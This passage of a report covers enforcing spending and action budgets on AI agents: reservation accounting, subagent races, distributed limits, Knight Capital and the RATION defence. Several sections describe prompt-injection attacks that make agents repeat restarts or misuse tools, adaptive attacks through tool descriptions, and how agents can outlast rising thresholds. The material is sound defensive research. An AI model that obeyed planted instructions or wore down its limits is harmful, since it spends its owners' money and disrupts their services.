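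Losses that appear late cause the largest overshoot. In the purchasing simulation by Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, a circuit breaker halted the fleet when observed losses reached the tolerance. Even with instant information, losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance, about $7,500 over. With the 50-step delay, they ended at 2.2 times, hardly better than the 2.4 times without any shared control, because most of the damage from the burst occurred before the breaker reacted. Even the result with instant information is optimistic, because a company rarely knows at once how much of a cancelled order's value it will recover.

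### Reserve, confirm and cancel

The remedy is to set the money aside before acting. Database researchers have used this idea since the 1980s, and Mohammadi and Bindschaedler apply it to accounts at three levels: the agent, its workflow and the organisation. Each account stores a committed total, for charges that are final, and a reserved total, for actions under way. An action passes through these steps:

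1. **Reserve.** The program checks that committed + reserved + c ≤ L in all three accounts. If any account fails, it refuses the action and changes nothing. Otherwise it adds c to all three reserved totals.
2. **Act.** The program sends the order.
3. **Confirm.** When the true charge is known, the program removes the reservation and adds the true charge to the committed totals.
4. **Cancel.** If the order definitely didn't go through, the program removes the reservation and adds nothing.

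Suppose the organisation has a limit of 1,000 dollars and has spent 900. The stationery agent has spent 50 of its 200 dollars, and its workflow has spent 300 of 500. The 80-dollar order fits all three accounts, so the program reserves the money. The catering agent has spent 40 of its 200 dollars, and its workflow 600 of 700. Its 60-dollar order fits both of those accounts but would bring the organisation to 1,040 dollars, so the program refuses it. The supplier then charges 72 dollars for the stationery. The organisation's account changes as follows:

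| Event | Committed | Reserved | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $900 | $0 | $100 |
| The stationery agent reserves $80 | $900 | $80 | $20 |
| The catering agent asks for $60 and gets a refusal | $900 | $80 | $20 |
| The stationery order settles at $72 | $972 | $0 | $28 |

If the supplier had rejected the stationery order, a cancellation would have freed all 100 dollars, and the catering agent's retry could have succeeded.

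The program has to check the balance and reserve the money in one indivisible operation. If another request could run between those two steps, both agents could again find 100 dollars available. As with two token buckets, the program must also check all three accounts before it reserves money in any of them.

Each reservation needs a unique ID so that a repeated confirmation counts only once. The reserved amount must also be an upper bound on the final charge. If the program reserves 80 dollars and the supplier charges 130, the account has to record 130 and can go over its limit.

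This bookkeeping is fast. In a test by Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, reserving and confirming on three levels took a median of 2.6 microseconds. They kept the accounts in one machine's memory, without writing to disk to protect the totals in a crash.

### When the outcome is unknown

Suppose the connection fails after the program sends the stationery order. The supplier may have accepted the order or may never have received it. The program should keep the full 80 dollars reserved until it finds out, even if the catering agent has to wait.

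Returning the money after a time limit isn't safe, because the stationery order could still go through after the catering agent has spent it. According to *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, waiting longer doesn't solve this, because a lost request and a slow reply look the same to the program. Similarly, a parent agent can't safely take back the budget of a subagent that only seems to have stopped.

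Only evidence from the receiver can establish whether the payment happened. A receipt shows that it did and what it cost. The reserved money can be released only if the receiver confirms that it never accepted the request and will reject it from now on, since the request may still be on its way. If neither a receipt nor this confirmation arrives, the paper's design counts the whole reservation as spent. A receipt that arrives later is recorded but doesn't release any money.

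A program that retries an order should reuse the original order number so that the supplier can recognise the repeat. This prevents a duplicate order but doesn't enforce the budget, because two orders with different numbers can still spend the same 100 dollars.

*Agent libOS* records each intended action and reserves the budget for it before contacting an outside service. If the system crashes before the result is certain, it marks the outcome as unknown and doesn't repeat the call after restarting. It can ask the service for a receipt, if the service supports this, and flag the task for attention.

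Reservations also let an agent block others without spending anything. If it reserves the last 100 dollars and never places an order, no other agent can use that money. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest letting old reservations expire when the budget runs low. This is safe only if the order hasn't been sent and can no longer be sent. To ensure this, the program can mark each order as ready to send before sending it. If an order has no mark, its reservation can expire, provided that the program also deletes the order.

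### Three subagents and one small budget

Khan tested the race with real model calls. Three subagents started together and shared a budget of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each call cost 23 units, so three calls cost 69. In the careless design, each subagent checked the shared counter, called the model and recorded the cost afterwards. All three checked before any had recorded a cost, and the total exceeded the budget in all 30 runs.

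Three more careful designs never passed it. Two of them, one in Python and one in the programming language Rust, kept a shared counter with a lock, which lets only one subagent at a time check the balance and reserve 31 units. The remaining design, also in Rust, split the budget before the subagents started, and Khan tested it with two budgets:

| Design | Budget | Calls allowed | Average spent | Runs over the limit |
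|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python counter without a lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python counter with a lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust counter with a lock (shorter prompt) | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust budget split in advance | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust budget split in advance | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The split budget of 60 units stayed within its limit because no subagent could make a call: each had 20 units but needed to reserve 31. The Python counter with a lock allowed only one call because two reservations would have totalled 62 units. A refused subagent could have reserved its 31 units if it had tried again after that call settled at 23.

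Khan set the model to give nearly the same answer every time, so the 30 runs are little more than one run repeated. They show that the race can happen and that reservations prevent it, but not how often it occurs in practice. The careless counter exceeded the budget only when it was below 69 units, so a test with a generous budget would have missed the fault.

Rust adds protection against a programmer's mistake. Its compiler, the program that checks code and translates it for the machine, tracks which part of the code owns each value, so code can't copy Khan's budget or reuse it after splitting it. The compiler rejected all three attempts to write the careless design in Rust. With a single agent, this protection made no difference, because a four-line Python counter with the same cost estimates also stayed within the limit in all 30 runs. Most of the agent frameworks with overruns in Khan's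 catalogue use Python, which has no such check.

When a budget is checked matters more than the programming language it is written in. Khan gave an agent a task that led to repeated retries and capped its spending at 2 cents. Five common controls went over the cap in all 30 runs. Three of them limited steps or turns instead of money, and two added up the cost only after each call. The Rust budget, which reserved money before each call, never went over. In a separate comparison at the same cap, a Python counter with a lock and the *Agent Contracts* software also stayed within it, because both refused the call that would have exceeded it.

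### How much to reserve

A model call costs at most the number of input tokens times the input price, plus the output token limit times the output price. The program has to estimate the number of input tokens. Khan's default method bases the estimate on the request's length in bytes and doubles the result for Anthropic's models. Without the doubling, the worst estimate was too low by a factor of 1.88, so doubling leaves little margin in that case.

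Cautious reservations tie up money. Khan puts the usual reservation at four to six times the true cost. Over 5,190 calls, the mean reservation was 6.2 times the true cost and the median was 2.5 times, so a minority of calls had very large reservations relative to their cost. An adaptive estimator lowered the median to 2.1 times. Having the provider count the tokens first brought reservations close to the true cost but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call.

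A single agent gets most of this money back when each call settles. In one of Khan's tests, an agent with 40 tasks and a 5-cent cap completed 22 tasks for 4.04 cents, and the program refused the rest. The average call cost about 0.18 cents, so the remaining 0.96 cents would have paid for five more. But the average reservation was 5.64 times the true cost, or about 1.04 cents, which was more than the agent had left. The problem is worse with parallel calls because each holds its reservation until it ends. With reservations of that size, a 5-cent cap has room for only four calls at a time.

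Khan's guarantee does not cover reasoning models because of their hidden tokens, which can amount to 5 to 50 times the visible output. If the provider lets the caller cap reasoning, the program can add that cap to the reservation. At 15 dollars per million tokens, a cap of 1,024 reasoning tokens adds about 1.5 cents.

The guarantee also depends on accurate usage reports. Khan simulated a provider that reported half the true usage, and 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded the limit. When the provider reported a fifth, every session exceeded it, by 138 per cent on average. Correcting the account against the true bill after every three calls cut the average excess to 23 per cent, but this works only if billing data arrive that quickly.

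### Accounts on several machines

A company may run its agents on many machines that share one budget. If the connection between two machines fails, each may still hold a copy of the balance showing that one payment is left. If each machine then makes a payment and sets its copy to zero, the copies will match when the connection returns, even though the machines made two payments and the budget allowed only one.

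Machines that share a firm limit must coordinate their spending. They can ask one central account before every action, which adds a delay and stops all work if that account is unreachable. Or they can divide the budget in advance, so that each machine spends only its own share. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* argues that a machine cut off from the others can't safely spend money that they could also spend, because it can't know whether they already have.

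Dividing the budget in advance also has a drawback. If two machines each hold 50 of the last 100 dollars, both can keep working without a connection, but neither can place the 80-dollar stationery order until the other transfers money to it. In the paper's design, the sending machine deducts the amount first, and neither machine can spend it while it is in transit. The transfer can end only once, by being accepted or cancelled. If the message gets lost, the money stays in transit, so the company can't use it but doesn't overspend.

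The paper proves that the total holds if every action passes through a trusted gateway and receivers report outcomes correctly. Its tests deliberately crashed two processes with small databases, but did not include a working company system. Khan's budget works only inside one program, and Khan leaves an account shared by several machines to future work.

Under a loose limit, machines spend first and compare their totals afterwards. The overshoot depends on how much they can spend between comparisons. If ten machines can each spend 20 dollars in that time, the total can be about 200 dollars over the limit. This is acceptable for a monthly model bill of 10,000 dollars but not for payments the company can't recover. The owner can allow for this by setting the limit 200 dollars lower, but each machine must then stop when it loses contact with the others. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler recommend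 keeping firm and loose budgets separate, because a loose one can't enforce safety.

### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Stock trading firms had to solve this problem earlier because their software can place thousands of orders a second. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, explained the causes in a 2013 order against the firm.

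Knight had installed new software for sending orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. On that server, the new instructions activated an old function that split a customer's order into smaller ones. A counter had once added up the shares bought or sold and stopped the function when the customer's order was complete. Knight had moved that counter to another part of the program in 2005 without retesting the function, so the function kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted long positions and $3.15 billion of short ones.

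Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected these positions, but no automatic control connected the limit to outgoing orders. Another system displayed the firm's positions after each trade, and staff had to notice any problem themselves. That system was therefore a slower version of the circuit breaker in the purchasing simulation.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010 before the loss, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to set limits on total credit and capital in advance, and to reject any order that would exceed them. The SEC explained that firms should count orders at entry rather than at execution, because exposure can build up very quickly. An open order therefore uses up part of the limit, as a reservation does. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule.

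## How large the limit should be and what happens when it is reached

A reservation keeps the total within the limit, but the limit may be too high to protect the owner or too low for the agent to do its job. The owner can base the limit on the loss the business can bear or on the amount that normal work uses.

### Starting from the loss the owner can bear

A company that can bear losses of 250,000 dollars a day might set the limit at that figure. But because the account adds up cautious charges, the company in the purchasing simulation then loses only about 120,000 dollars on average when the account is full.

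Mohammadi and Bindschaedler repeated the simulated day with different limits and the same tolerance. With a limit equal to the tolerance, the fleet placed all the ordinary orders that came before the price alert and 14 per cent of the orders that the alert triggered. With half that limit, it still placed 93 per cent of ordinary orders. This figure presumably also covers only the time before the alert, since a full day of ordinary orders would use about 212,500 dollars and the account had room for 125,000. Runs exceeded the tolerance more often once the limit passed 1.5 times the tolerance, and about a third did so at twice the tolerance.

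A limit of 1.5 times the tolerance, or 375,000 dollars, leaves less room for mistakes in the charges than the lower limit does. A full account would still lose only about 180,000 dollars on average, which is below the tolerance, but charges 30 per cent too low would be enough to raise the average loss to the tolerance. At the lower limit, as in the earlier test, the charges would have to be about half the correct amount.

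### Starting from what normal work uses

For many actions, nobody has decided how much is too much. In an example from Du and colleagues, a planted log entry makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission to restart the service, but the repeated restarts keep the service unavailable. Past runs can show how many restarts a normal task needs.

The RATION system gives each task its own limits. Before the agent starts, a language model turns the user's request into rules. A rule can restrict a value (send only to this address), cap one action (at most 200 dollars per transfer) or cap a total (at most three emails). The model's input includes the request, the task's category and the list of tools, but not the web pages or files in which an attacker might plant an instruction.

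The other limits come from past runs. RATION sorts earlier requests into categories, such as payments or scheduling, and records the tool calls, write calls and tokens that each run used. Write calls include those that contact an outside party. The threshold for each quantity is the 95th percentile, the value that 95 per cent of past runs did not exceed. If there are fewer than 20 past runs, the threshold is the highest value on record. RATION also lists the tools that past runs in the category used. A request that fits no category gets every tool and the highest threshold of any category.

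A program that contains no language model then checks each call. It blocks any call that breaks a rule from the request or uses an unlisted tool, and gives the agent the reason. If a threshold has been passed or the call would pass it, the program holds the call, asks the agent to reconsider and multiplies that threshold by 1.5. About 5 per cent of normal runs exceed each of the three thresholds, so between 5 and 15 per cent should be paused at least once, depending on how many runs exceed more than one.

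### What each rule contributed

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four benchmarks in which attackers plant instructions in material that agents read. On DTap, the hardest, it cut successful attacks from 38.7 to 16.5 per cent of runs, and the share of tasks that agents completed under attack rose slightly, from 65.7 to 69.1 per cent. On the other three, it cut successful attacks from around half of runs to at most 1.4 per cent. Those three tests used GPT-4.1. The newer GPT-5.4 resisted nearly all the attacks on two of them without a defence, so RATION would have added little there.

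To separate the effects, Du and colleagues switched on the rules one group at a time, for the telecom tasks in DTap and for the benchmark AgentDyn:

| Rules in force | DTap telecom: attacks that succeeded | DTap telecom: tasks completed under attack | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 80.6% | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| Single-action rules from the request | 17.2% | 79.3% | 22.4% | 59.4% |
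| The same, plus totals from the request | 14.7% | 78.5% | 9.1% | 63.0% |
| The same, plus the list of usual tools | 6.4% | 77.0% | 5.9% | 63.6% |
| The same, plus thresholds from past runs | 6.4% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 57.3% |

Single-action rules accounted for most of the reduction in attack success. The two cumulative steps together contributed about 18 of the 52 percentage points on AgentDyn and only 2.5 of 36 on the telecom tasks. These shares might have been different if the steps had been applied in another order, because some attacks break several rules.

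The thresholds from past runs blocked no additional attacks on the telecom tasks. They blocked more attacks on AgentDyn, but agents also completed 6 percentage points fewer tasks under attack. Without attacks, completion on AgentDyn fell from 70.0 to 63.3 per cent, although the margin of error is about 12 points. Using the 80th percentile or the highest past value instead of the 95th percentile changed attack success by less than one point.

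Du and colleagues also tested RATION against two automated attacks that used knowledge of the defence to rewrite the planted text after each attempt. The attacks succeeded in 12.0 and 15.7 per cent of runs on the telecom tasks, compared with 64.5 and 42.2 per cent without a defence. Most of the successes against RATION exploited tool descriptions, which RATION treats as trusted. When the program restored the original descriptions before each run, both rates fell to 1.2 per cent.

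These tests cover attacks within one task. RATION keeps separate totals for each task, so it wouldn't detect an attacker who spreads the harm over many tasks that each stay below the thresholds.

A new agent has no past runs from which to set a limit. Du and colleagues had a model invent requests and set thresholds from the resulting runs. Attack success hardly changed, but on one benchmark the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 80 to 48 per cent. A pilot period with real tasks and close supervision would be a safer basis for the limit.

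### A threshold that keeps rising

Because each pause raises the threshold, RATION doesn't cap the number of calls, write calls or tokens. Suppose the threshold is 20 write calls. The program pauses the agent at 20, then at 30, 45, 67 and so on. An agent that simply repeats its request after each pause can make 1,000 write calls after ten pauses. In general, an agent that makes n calls against a threshold T meets about

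log(n/T) / log 1.5

pauses, rounded up. Only the totals that the user stated in the request are firm.

The pause works if the model drops the planted instruction when asked to reconsider. That seems to have happened on AgentDyn, but the pause relies on the same model that the attacker has already misled. An owner who wants a firm limit could end the run at the third pause, which would keep the total at or below 2.25 times the original threshold. Du and colleagues suggest asking the user, if one is available, to confirm the call.

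When an owner recalculates thresholds from the past month's runs, someone has to review the paused runs and include only the legitimate ones. Including every paused run can make the thresholds creep upwards, while excluding them all removes the top few per cent of runs each month, so the thresholds creep down.

### Using both figures

A limit should be high enough for the agent's normal work and low enough that the owner can bear the loss if every action it allows goes wrong. Past use helps only with the first. Suppose a support agent pays at most 40 refunds on 95 per cent of days, and the company could bear the loss from 100 wrong ones. A limit of about 50 is better than 100, because the agent would rarely need the extra refunds and they would mostly increase the damage a fault or an attacker could do. If the agent needed to pay 150 refunds on a normal day, no limit would allow that work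 and keep the possible loss bearable. The company would have to reduce the possible loss, for example by delaying payment for a day so that wrong refunds could be cancelled, or have staff check some of the refunds.

The threshold and the limit can also apply to different accounts. A threshold of 20 write calls per task suits a single run, but at that threshold a thousand tasks a day could make 20,000 write calls. The limit on the company's whole account therefore has to be based on the loss the company can tolerate.

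### Responses at the limit

| Response | Work that continues | Where it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | All of it | Slow overspending | The loss grows until someone reacts |
| Slow down | All of it, at a lower speed | Busy but legitimate periods | The total still rises |
| Restrict to reading | Investigation and reports | Agents that change records | Reading can expose data and uses tokens |
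| Ask a person | What the person approves | Rare, large actions | Delay, and approval by habit |
| Stop | None | Loops and losses nobody can recover | Half-finished work |

An alert helps only if it leaves enough time to react. With Fastly's example limits, an email at 300 dollars and a block at 400, an engineer who spends 20 dollars a day has five days to respond. The accounting agent that ran up about 50,000 dollars in under an hour would have spent the 100 dollars between them in about seven seconds.

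Slowing an agent down gives people more time to check on it before it uses up its budget. If an agent has 1,000 calls left and makes 100 a minute, it runs out in ten minutes. At 10 a minute, it takes an hour and forty minutes. But if the calls are harmful, the agent can still make all 1,000.

The AWS guidance *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends limits per reasoning cycle, per task and per day, checked before each call. It advises slowing calls down as the daily limit approaches, since high use may be normal, but cutting off any session that reaches its own limit on steps or cost. The guidance contains no measurements. It also advises a cost review before an owner adds an expensive tool or upgrades the model, which is sensible because either change can make an old limit too tight.

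Owners should test whether a provider's hard stop actually blocks calls, because one Google Cloud customer received an $18,400 bill despite a spending cap of $1,400. A test with a cap of a few cents would show how far spending runs past it.

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, give the agent a chance to find another way. Their system scores the risk of each step and deducts it from a budget for the whole run. Before a step, it samples several possible outcomes, takes a weighted average of the worst ones and compares it with what remains:

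1. If the risk is below the remaining budget, the step goes ahead.
2. If it exactly equals the remaining budget, the step goes ahead and the run then ends.
3. If it is higher, the system rejects the step, returns to the state before it and asks for a different action. After several failed attempts, for example three, it gives a fixed safe answer and ends the run.

The second case will be rare unless the scores are round numbers, so in practice the system either allows a step or looks for a substitute. In tests with four models, attacks placed directly in the prompt succeeded 45 per cent of the time. When Pan and colleagues removed only the budget check, the attacks succeeded about 85 per cent of the time on average, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack barely changed. A larger budget let through more legitimate work and more attacks. The budget clearly helped, but it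 needs other controls beside it because almost half of the attacks still succeeded.

### Work left half done

Stopping an agent at an arbitrary point can cause harm. Suppose an agent moves each customer to a new database with three write calls, which copy the record, redirect the account and delete the original. With a limit of 100 write calls, it moves 33 customers and copies the record of the 34th before the program stops it, leaving that customer in both databases.

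The program can avoid this by reserving all three calls before the agent starts on a customer, so it would refuse the 34th customer entirely. For longer jobs, the owner can set a lower limit at which the agent may not begin new tasks and a higher one at which it must stop. A small separate allowance for undoing the latest steps also helps if, like a refund, it covers only changes that restore an original value.

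### Approvals and exceptions

If an agent asks a person for approval 20 times a day and one request in 500 is bad, the reviewer sees a bad one about every 25 working days, and by then may be approving out of habit. So many good requests also suggest that the limit is too low. Raising it slightly, or grouping requests so that the reviewer sees the combined total, would leave more time for unusual requests. The owner can check that the reviewer is paying attention by occasionally sending a request that should be rejected.

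Approvals also need a limit. In the design by Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, the approver opens a separate account for exceptions, which records the extra exposure, and can approve only a set number of actions per window. The fleet's ordinary limit stays the same. If the approver raised it instead, any agent could use the increase, which might remain after the emergency.

One study simulated allowing exceptions after a price alert had used up the budget. With up to 50 exceptions per window, 93 per cent of the work after the burst went through, and the exceptions added 75,000 dollars of recorded exposure. The 93 per cent doesn't show whether the approvals were wise. The study also counts only unapproved losses when deciding whether a run exceeded the tolerance, which makes the company look safer than it is, because approved losses cost just as much. If the company can't bear more than 250,000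 dollars in total losses, it has to set aside part of that sum for exceptions and lower the ordinary limit to match.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also propose, but did not test, tightening the rules gradually as the budget runs low, for example by using more cautious charges. In their simulation, raising the share of losses a charge covers from 95 to 99 per cent would increase the charge from 0.52 to about 0.64 of an order's value, so the remaining budget would allow about a fifth fewer orders.

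### Limits that an attacker uses up

An attacker can exploit a hard limit by using up the budget, which stops honest work even if little money is stolen. Twenty hijacked purchasing agents could do this despite the cap of 5 per cent of the budget per agent. The owner can reserve part of the budget for essential work, such as orders for medical supplies, and block other agents from spending it.

RATION's rising thresholds are harder to exploit in this way because a paused agent can resume. A hard limit is worth the risk of an interruption when the agent could cause unrecoverable losses. For token use or database queries, a pause is often enough, with a hard limit set much higher.

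### Agents that can see their budget

An agent that knows how much of its budget remains might plan better, or it might rush and skip checks. There is little evidence for either. In the experiments described earlier, agents mostly paid little attention to a distant limit, and the more capable ones were not reliably better at predicting how much more of the budget they would need.

Zhang and colleagues stated the limit in the prompt of every agent with a question budget, so their experiments didn't separate the effect of knowing the limit from the effect of enforcing it. The extra step that reviewed each proposed question was also given the number remaining, but this was evidently not enough for it to choose well. Without a record of the user's earlier answers, the review removed useful and useless questions alike, and the average task score was 0.7 points lower than with the limit alone,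 for the same demand on the user's attention. With the record, it removed 20 per cent of the questions rated least valuable and 5 per cent of those rated most valuable.

An owner can show an agent its budget without relying on the agent to manage it. This is most useful before the work starts, because an agent that sees it has 100 write calls for a job that needs 300 can report the problem instead of stopping a third of the way through.

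### How often an agent may interrupt

A limit on an agent's questions can be set by weighing how much another question would improve the result against the user attention it would take. When Zhang and colleagues let agents ask without limit, questions beyond the third added 1.8 points to the task score per unit of user attention, about half the average of 3.5. A limit of three is therefore better for a user who would give up more than about two points to save one unit of attention.

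The best number of questions also depends on the model. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much per unit of attention as any other model. When each unit of attention was valued at three points, those two and GPT-OSS-120B did best with two or three questions, and the other five models did best with one. Results also depend on how the simulated users behave. In a smaller test with one question allowed, reviewing questions against the record raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 11.7 points when users revealed only what the model asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points under the benchmarks' original instructions. On research tasks, question limits reduced attention use by only about 16 per cent and lowered scores by 3.1 points.

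When an agent reached the limit in these tests, the system refused further questions and the agent carried on without an answer. That is reasonable if the question is about a colour preference. But if the question is whether to pay an unfamiliar supplier, carrying on means paying without approval. Such requests should therefore not count towards the limit, and the system should hold the payment if nobody replies.
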